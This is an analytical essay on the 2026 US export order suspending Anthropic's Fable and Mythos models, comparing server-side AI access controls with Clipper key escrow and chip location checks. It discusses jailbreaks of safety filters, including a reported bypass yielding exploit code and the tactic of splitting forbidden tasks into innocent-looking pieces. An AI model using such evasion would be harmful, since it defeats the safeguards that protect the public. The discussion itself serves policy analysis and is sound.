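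A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not determine its customers' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller public defence, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown the government a bypass that could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused.

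Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws it had seen Fable find were minor and already known. It also said it had never promised perfect filters, and argued that recalling a model over a finding like this would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading developer. This argument has some force, because by December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

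By the end of June, Anthropic had studied Amazon's report with the government and tested other models on the same material. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write it too. Anthropic added that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

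These results make the original finding look minor, but the tests covered only what Amazon had found, so they don't fully answer the government's worry. Only Fable's filters kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, and an official who had just seen one request get past them could reasonably wonder what else would. But the government published no evidence of its own that the bypass went further, and when FAR.AI attacked Fable in July, after Anthropic had added a new filter, it found no universal jailbreak.

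Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in ordinary licence applications. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

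### What came back, and on what terms

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted his warning that he could change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

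| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with other Glasswing partners to follow |

The government's influence outlasted its order, as the last entry in the table shows. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to bring back the remaining American and foreign partners.

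Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The company would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. If it broke these commitments, or if circumstances changed, the department could reimpose the licence requirement.

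Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It would also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of the safeguards, contribute computing power to joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for judging bypasses. One criterion is how much a bypass adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, the point on which the two sides had disagreed in June.

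The new filter stops the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine programming.

### The charge of retaliation

Many critics suspected the order had more to do with Anthropic than with Fable. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred contractors from using its models in their work for the armed forces. Anthropic was still fighting that label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted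 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priorities had shifted to "taking down Anthropic".

The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons and what a company must do to satisfy it.

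There is also evidence against the charge. The complaint came from Amazon, which had a large stake in Anthropic's success. The department lifted the order in under three weeks, and in the same month the administration also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it was on better terms. It did this by request rather than by order, but according to Sacks, Anthropic had also received a request first and turned it down. Both explanations can be true, since a sincere worry about security may lead officials to treat a company they dislike more harshly. Nobody outside the government can say how much each motive mattered, because Lutnick did not have to justify the letter to anyone.

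### Whether using a model is an export

The legal authority for the order was also doubtful. People who use Fable never get its weights, and the Commerce Department advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that House members thought it lacked that power.

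Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might reply. Officials could argue that access eventually gives the technology away, because foreign laboratories can question an American model many thousands of times and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules already treat a similar risk leniently. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't count showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

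Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "at least a facially plausible" one. Export law can cover information needed to build a controlled item, so it might cover an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon. Even then, a ban on all access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was in dispute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

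### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

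A week later, CNBC reported that the government was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that decision themselves, through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' republished version of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

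The White House says it completed the voluntary framework on 1 August, the deadline in the executive order. It did not publish the text, the names of the companies taking part or the legal basis. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested all three under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September to get them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

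### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, which published his *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argued that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government, he wrote, sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early and, in the case of GPT-5.6, gave the signal for its public release. He argued that companies cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October on the legal site Lawfare, noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

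A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had reached a similar conclusion in June from the political right, and said that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed it. Kessler gave the best support for this conclusion when a congressman asked him how to get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

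Conner's description seems fair for the largest American developers, though it rests on one order and one request. A company has little real choice if it expects an export order for ignoring the framework and would lose all its customers when the order arrives. The administration can point out that the executive order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence, that OpenAI agreed to its request and that the one compulsory order lasted 18 days. A company could in principle ignore the framework, release its model and hear nothing. In the 1990s the government similarly used export controls to make key recovery attractive to companies that no law required to build it, but its 1996 offer came with published terms.

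An official licence would in some ways treat companies better, since they could read the criteria and challenge a refusal. Conner worries that a president could use unofficial licensing to give one party's national committee a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while the other party's committee waited, and that nobody outside the government would know.

Conner thinks the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic's position is similar. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had proposed such a power, based on outside experts' assessments, with protection against political favouritism.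 Members of Congress have introduced bills to create one, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned in October that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use it and when.

### The order beside a Clipper wiretap

The table sets an ordinary criminal wiretap under the 1994 rules for Clipper keys beside Lutnick's order.

| | Releasing a Clipper key | The order of 12 June 2026 |
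|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A judge approved the wiretap, and two escrow agents released the key on a certificate | The commerce secretary |
| Who lost something | One suspect, and the people on the other end of the calls | Every user of two models |
| Rules for this use | Published in February 1994 | None published for AI models |
| How long it lasted | Until the wiretap ended, with a court order lasting 30 days | Until further notice |
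| What the government gained | The words of the calls | No one's words, only an end to the service |
| Who knew | The investigators, the agents and the telephone company | Everyone, within hours |

The Clipper procedure was narrower than the order and involved more people, though the escrow agents could not question a certificate. A suspect could not object either, because a wiretap works only if its target doesn't know about it. Anthropic could protest publicly the same night, and it got the order lifted by negotiating. Its customers had no part in those talks, and most of them were never suspected of anything.

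Some of the difference comes from what each power does. American law requires police to get a judge's approval before they listen to a private conversation or obtain a ChatGPT user's records, as the 2025 warrant showed. Export law developed to control shipments of goods, where a mistaken refusal mainly hurt the seller. A mistaken refusal that cuts off an API hurts everyone who was using the product that day. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using Fable three days after its launch.

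### Why the government needed no back door

Neither AT&T nor the government could change how a Clipper phone worked once a customer had taken it home, so the designers had to build in a way for police to decrypt its calls beforehand and store a key for every chip. Anthropic's models run on its own servers or those of cloud companies that sell them, such as Amazon or Google, and Anthropic and these companies control whether customers can keep using them. Because the government had legal power over Anthropic, it could use that control without designing anything.

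That power extends to only some providers. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could reproduce Fable's exploit code, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and Lutnick could not order it to switch anything off. Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit on AI and national security, told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models on the American market.

How precisely a government can control access through a provider depends on what the provider knows about its customers. Anthropic could restore Mythos to a list of named organisations because it had vetted its Mythos customers one by one. It knew far less about the public using Fable, so it could only turn that model on or off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig has since advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A provider that checked nationality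 could obey another such order without disconnecting any Americans, which would give officials less reason to hesitate before issuing one.

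## Where key escrow and structured access are alike and where they differ

Since 1993, governments and companies have proposed or tried at least five ways of letting people use a technology while someone else keeps some control over it. The table compares them on the four questions.

| | Who holds the control, and who can order its use? | What does the law-abiding user give up? | Does it hold against evaders? | What else can people use? |
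|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Two executive-branch agencies held the key halves; investigators got them by certifying a wiretap | Secrecy from the government, and safety from anyone who robs the key store | No; callers could encrypt first with something else | AT&T's other models, PGP, an ordinary telephone |
| Key recovery | A company, sometimes the customer's own, would hold a spare key; police could get it with legal authority | The same, plus the protection of destroying a key after use | No; suspects could pick a product without it | Any product at home, foreign products abroad |
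| API-only access | The developer decides; courts can order it to hand over records | Private queries, offline use, certainty that the model will stay available | Partly; skilled attackers get through at a cost | Open-weight models some months behind |
| Vetted access | The provider vets users, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | The same, plus proof of identity and records of sensitive work | Partly; accounts can be stolen and insiders can turn dishonest | Another provider's scheme, open-weight models |
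| June 2026 order | The commerce secretary gave the order and Anthropic carried it out | The whole service, for 18 days in Fable's case | Yes for two models, with no effect on others | Anthropic's older models, its rivals' models, open-weight models |

### Looking afterwards and blocking beforehand

A Clipper phone would have encrypted any conversation, including one between two people planning a poisoning. The police could have listened only if they already suspected one of the callers and had a wiretap on the line. Key escrow was a way to keep wiretaps working, and a wiretap gathers evidence about people without stopping them from talking.

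If one of the two asks a commercial AI model how to make the poison, the provider can refuse before the user has learned anything. This doesn't require anyone to suspect the user, because a classifier checks everyone's requests. The user also can't train the model to stop refusing, because the provider never hands it over. Under key escrow, people had the encryption tool itself, and the government kept a key.

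Each approach suits a different harm. Listening afterwards works when a crime takes time and the police have a lead, but it comes too late once someone has learned a dangerous recipe. Blocking suits harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of a new virus, but the provider has to judge everyone's requests, and almost everyone is harmless. Suppose a classifier checks 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand harmless requests for every dangerous one. If it wrongly stopped only one in a thousand harmless requests, it would still stop about a hundred of them for every dangerous one.

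Mistakes are also easier for the people affected to notice under structured access than under key escrow. A chemist whose question the model wrongly refuses knows at once and can rephrase it, complain or go elsewhere, while someone whose calls the police wrongly tapped may learn of it long afterwards or never.

An AI provider can also review past use through its logs. In this respect structured access allows more oversight than escrow did, because the government could not recover a Clipper call that nobody had recorded, even with the keys.

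The order of June 2026 fits neither approach, because it cut off harmless and dangerous uses alike. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that officials were right to act on the risk but had found that they "only had one regulatory tool". Clipper's designers, by contrast, had time to build a procedure for the purpose.

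The two approaches are most alike in the trust they require. Clipper customers couldn't inspect Skipjack or the escrow agents' safes, just as API customers can't inspect the provider's filters or log. The AI companies have done better on outside testing. Groups such as AISI and FAR.AI repeatedly attack their safeguards and publish what they find. Clipper went on sale after five invited experts had reviewed its cipher, and Blaze found the flaw in its access field a year later.

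### The argument that AI limits will fail as Clipper did

Several writers expect limits on AI to go the way of limits on encryption. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, lists three earlier failures to control technology or information, involving cryptography, copied music and films, and the source code of the Unix operating system. He concludes in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that protecting weights will matter less as models improve. Corgea, a software-security company, calls the June order a rerun of the crypto wars. It summarizes the case against such orders as "the capability diffuses anyway, and your restriction binds the law-abiding first". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argues more broadly in the conversation *AI Doesn’t Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that governments are rushing to regulate before they understand the technology,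 and that open source has historically sped up innovation.

The argument depends on four claims: equivalents are freely available, copying costs nothing, wrongdoers will not comply, and foreign customers will leave. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

#### Equivalents are freely available

In the 1990s this was truer of computers than of telephones. People who wanted to encrypt files could buy DES products in many countries or download PGP, but those who wanted an encrypted telephone had few options besides AT&T's devices, and most went without one.

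For AI models the claim now holds with a delay of some months, and many developers evidently find the open-weight alternatives good enough. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Lawfare reported that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers have already decided to shop around, so the figure probably overstates how readily everyone else would switch.

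Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* gives the best reason to expect some delay to last. Controls on encryption failed because it is mathematics, which anyone can reproduce for free, and publishing DES gave every competent programmer the cipher. The methods for training AI models are public too, but using them at the frontier takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running together for months. The chips must exchange data constantly, at speeds that only special wiring inside one site can provide. If volunteers tried to do the work over the internet, their machines would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another.

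Lawfare objects that three years of tighter limits on chips and chip-making machines did not create a lasting gap between American and Chinese models, and that the gap narrowed instead. It might have narrowed faster without the limits. But close substitutes still reached the market despite the scarcity of chips, and how hard they were to make doesn't matter to users.

#### Copying costs nothing

Once someone has a model's file, copying it is easy. Muffett mentions people who run models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers. At four bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 336 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download in seven and a half hours. That is far larger than PGP, which fit on a floppy disk, but a one-night download won't deter anyone who really wants the model.

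API customers never get the model file. This is the main objection to comparing AI models with encryption, and even Corgea accepts it, calling a model "a served product with a real chokepoint" that a government can restrict more effectively than cryptography. Clipper's history also supports it, since the NSA kept Skipjack, the chip's cipher, secret until it chose to publish it in 1998. Clipper failed because few people wanted it and because DES had been public since the 1970s, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a developer can withhold a technology.

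Export controls on encryption are a closer precedent for API-only access than key escrow is. They held back companies but not people who gave software away, and AI developers divide in much the same way. Companies that sell access to their models have a commercial reason to guard the weights even without a law, while a company that publishes its weights is in the same position as Zimmermann when he gave PGP away. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the export control list, but President Trump rescinded the rule.

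Muffett's favourite comparison is Unix. AT&T let universities have the source code under severe legal restrictions, which researchers largely ignored, sharing copies with each other. By his account, this went on from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, a free system, became a credible replacement. But API customers don't have a copy of the model, whereas the universities had a copy of the code. Supporters of AI limits would also be very pleased to delay a dangerous ability by twenty years. Muffett's claim that developers who publish can overtake those who don't is stronger, because in AI that takes months.

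#### Wrongdoers will not comply

The strongest objection to Clipper was that suspects could avoid it, because the scheme worked only if they bought the chip and did not encrypt their words beforehand. A filter on a server checks whatever arrives, so it needs no cooperation from the person it restrains.

A user can still try to disguise a request, or break a forbidden task into pieces that look innocent. This resembles encrypting a message before speaking it into a Clipper phone, but it is harder to do well. Two friends who encrypt a message with pencil and paper can hide the time of a meeting completely, but a disguised request has to stay clear enough for the model to do the work, and it leaves a record that the provider can study. Some attackers still get through, and others turn to a less careful company or an open-weight model. The claim that users can get around the controls is therefore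 mostly wrong about one careful provider, but it is still a serious objection to relying on careful providers alone.

#### Foreign customers will leave

American companies said this throughout the 1990s, and officials came to believe it. But the best test, the Swedish reaction to Lotus Notes, had mixed results.

The June order gave customers abroad a stronger reason to leave American suppliers than Clipper did, because it cut off a service they were already using. In Corgea's view, the order mostly gave Chinese developers time to catch up. It can't have given them much, because Anthropic's research could continue during those 18 days, though its foreign staff lost the use of two models for part of that time. The Chinese models' rise on OpenRouter also began long before the order, and price explains some of it, since Lawfare puts their cost at a fraction of their rivals'. The order may matter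 more to a foreign bank choosing a supplier for the next five years. The bank now knows that officials in Washington can withdraw an American model overnight and have reserved the right to do so again.

### The argument that a server solves what Clipper could not

Clipper's designers had to control a device that was already in the customer's hands, so they needed a secret cipher, a tamper-resistant chip and a checksum. A company that keeps its model on a server needs none of these, which makes a server the better way to enforce limits.

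Structured access exposes users' conversations more than key escrow did. Clipper's escrow agents held keys but no conversations, so a thief who stole both halves of a unit key would still have needed a recording of the calls. An AI provider holds the readable text, so someone who breaks into its log needs nothing more. The critics' warning about thieves therefore applies more strongly to stored conversations than to stored keys. A provider could delete conversations immediately, but it would then be unable to notice a pattern spread over many requests, which may be the only sign of an attacker who splits a task into pieces.

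Server-side control also concentrates power. An AI company can refuse or expel a user on its own, whereas an ordinary Clipper wiretap needed a judge, a telephone company and two escrow agents.

Gretzinger describes one proposed remedy, in which thousands of people in many countries, rather than a single company, would hold a capable model's weights, run it together and vote on its rules. There would be no central server for a state to seize and no central operator to coerce. He thinks this would work with present technology for existing models. It would not help anyone train new ones, because training still has to happen in one place on concentrated hardware. He also doubts that the owners would govern themselves well, since such organisations have tended either to reach no decisions or to fall under the control of a small, motivated group.

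If each member held a complete copy of the model, any of them could ignore the vote and run it alone. If each held only a piece, the group could enforce its rules, but enough members would have to stay online and agree. Sharing the model among members protects people from having it taken away, but it gives up most of the ability to refuse anyone, which was the reason for keeping the model on a server.

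Open-weight rivals limit how long the server's advantage lasts, and a government that wants more time has to slow them down. People can smuggle the chips used for training, although Gretzinger says that nobody can smuggle a training run itself. The American effort to stop chip smuggling has led to the dispute in which the two sides argue most directly about Clipper.

### Nvidia's objection to controls built into chips

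Nvidia designs the processors that most developers use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers have been evading the rules. According to Reuters, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill in early 2025 that would have had regulators require a way to track chips after their sale and a way to stop a chip from starting up if it lacked a proper export licence.

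On 15 May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require chipmakers to build in a way to check where their chips are (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

Nvidia answered in August 2025 with a post on its website, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post attacked kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely without its owner's consent. Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and the company argued that a hacker could find a switch meant for officials. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not consider features such as "find my phone" to be kill switches, because they are optional software that the user controls.

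In the post, Nvidia then cited Clipper, which it said "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors" for three reasons: researchers found fundamental flaws in it, it created central weak points that an enemy could exploit, and government access destroyed users' confidence.

Only part of Nvidia's account fits the history. Nvidia says the flaws let malicious parties tamper with the software, but that is not what happened, and Clipper's cipher was in a tamper-resistant chip. The flaw Blaze found let a chip's owner escape the escrow but gave a stranger no way to eavesdrop. The second reason is sound, because the store of keys was a weak point of that kind. The third is also sound, although most buyers had ignored secure telephones of every kind. Clipper also had no kill switch, so the government could have listened to a Clipper phone but could not have turned it off.

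#### What a location check does

A location check reveals less than an escrowed key and does less than a kill switch. In the version Foster described before the bill's introduction, the chip answers a cryptographic challenge, as S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) explains. A simple form would work like this:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
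2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. It works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds came from at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose a company has a licence to run its chips near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a checking server in Singapore. A reply within six milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

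The method works because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed one up. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but a slow one may mean only that the network is busy, so it cannot by itself show that the chip has gone to China. Chips that repeatedly answer late or stop answering would come under suspicion. A smuggler who could extract a chip's secret key might answer from the approved site while the chip worked elsewhere, so the chip's makers would have to protect that key as Clipper's makers protected theirs.

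Tim Fist, a former engineer cited in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects the method to identify which country a chip is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back.

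| | Escrowed Clipper key | Location check | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lets officials do | Decrypt a suspect's calls | Estimate where a chip is | Stop a chip from working |
| Whom it touches | People under a wiretap and those they talk to | Every owner of a covered chip | Every owner of a chip with the switch |
| What an intruder could gain | Past and future calls | A map of where the chips are | The power to shut down data centres |

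The check does not require a store of keys like the escrow agents'. With an ordinary digital signature, the secret key stays in the chip, and the server needs only the matching public key, which can't be used to read anyone's data or impersonate the chip. The owner has to reveal some commercially sensitive information about how many chips it has and where they are, and accept another piece of software that might contain mistakes. The privacy objection to Clipper therefore applies only weakly. Nvidia's objection about remote disabling applies fully to the start-up lock in Foster's first plan, but not to a chip that only reports its location.

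#### The supporters' reply

The bill's supporters say that Nvidia attacked it for something it does not contain. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft it examined avoided any suggestion of a mandatory kill switch. The draft barred features that would weaken security or disable a chip "without due process". That phrase leaves room for disabling a chip with due process, but the draft put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

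The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety measures, adds that the bill requires no particular technology and would accept periodic inspections, which suit data centres without internet connections. In response to the charge that the technology is unproven, it says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. It says adding a location check would take little extra work because those chips already report their temperature and power use. Trade associations wanted proof that the technology works worldwide before the law took effect. The Fund called that a catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it.

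Nvidia's position has been unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately reacted to the same requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

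Nvidia's next step supports him. On 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software estimates location from signal delay and data the servers send, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia had not said when the requirement would begin.

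Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were indeed moving computers with Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The new requirement partly conflicts with what Nvidia wrote in August 2025, when it contrasted dangerous hardware with optional tools under the user's control. For these customers the tool is no longer optional, though they know about the software and nothing suggests that it can disable a chip.

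#### Where the bill stands

Inspections may be the weak point. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among software, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that companies can move illicit chips out before an audit if they know the schedule. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The first measures would come within a year of the law's passage, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. The department would have up to two years from passage to assess stronger measures and two more to require them, so a law passed this month might not bring them until December 2030. The rule applies to a chip when someone exports it or transfers it abroad, which seems to leave out chips already overseas until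 they move again.

The text does resemble Clipper in one respect. It would allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the country. This central register would not unlock anyone's data, but other governments would want to see it. Clipper's escrow agents also had to guard a database, though losing theirs would have done far more damage.

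In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others on chips to the annual defence bill. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months and act against Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres. The other, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines.

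Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

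Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he will introduce a stricter bill, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would restore much of the start-up lock he proposed in 2025. By refusing or withdrawing a licence, an official could then stop a data centre in another country from using its own hardware. Nobody had that power over the owner of a Clipper phone. Nvidia's warning about kill switches is a better argument against this plan than against the bill now before Congress.
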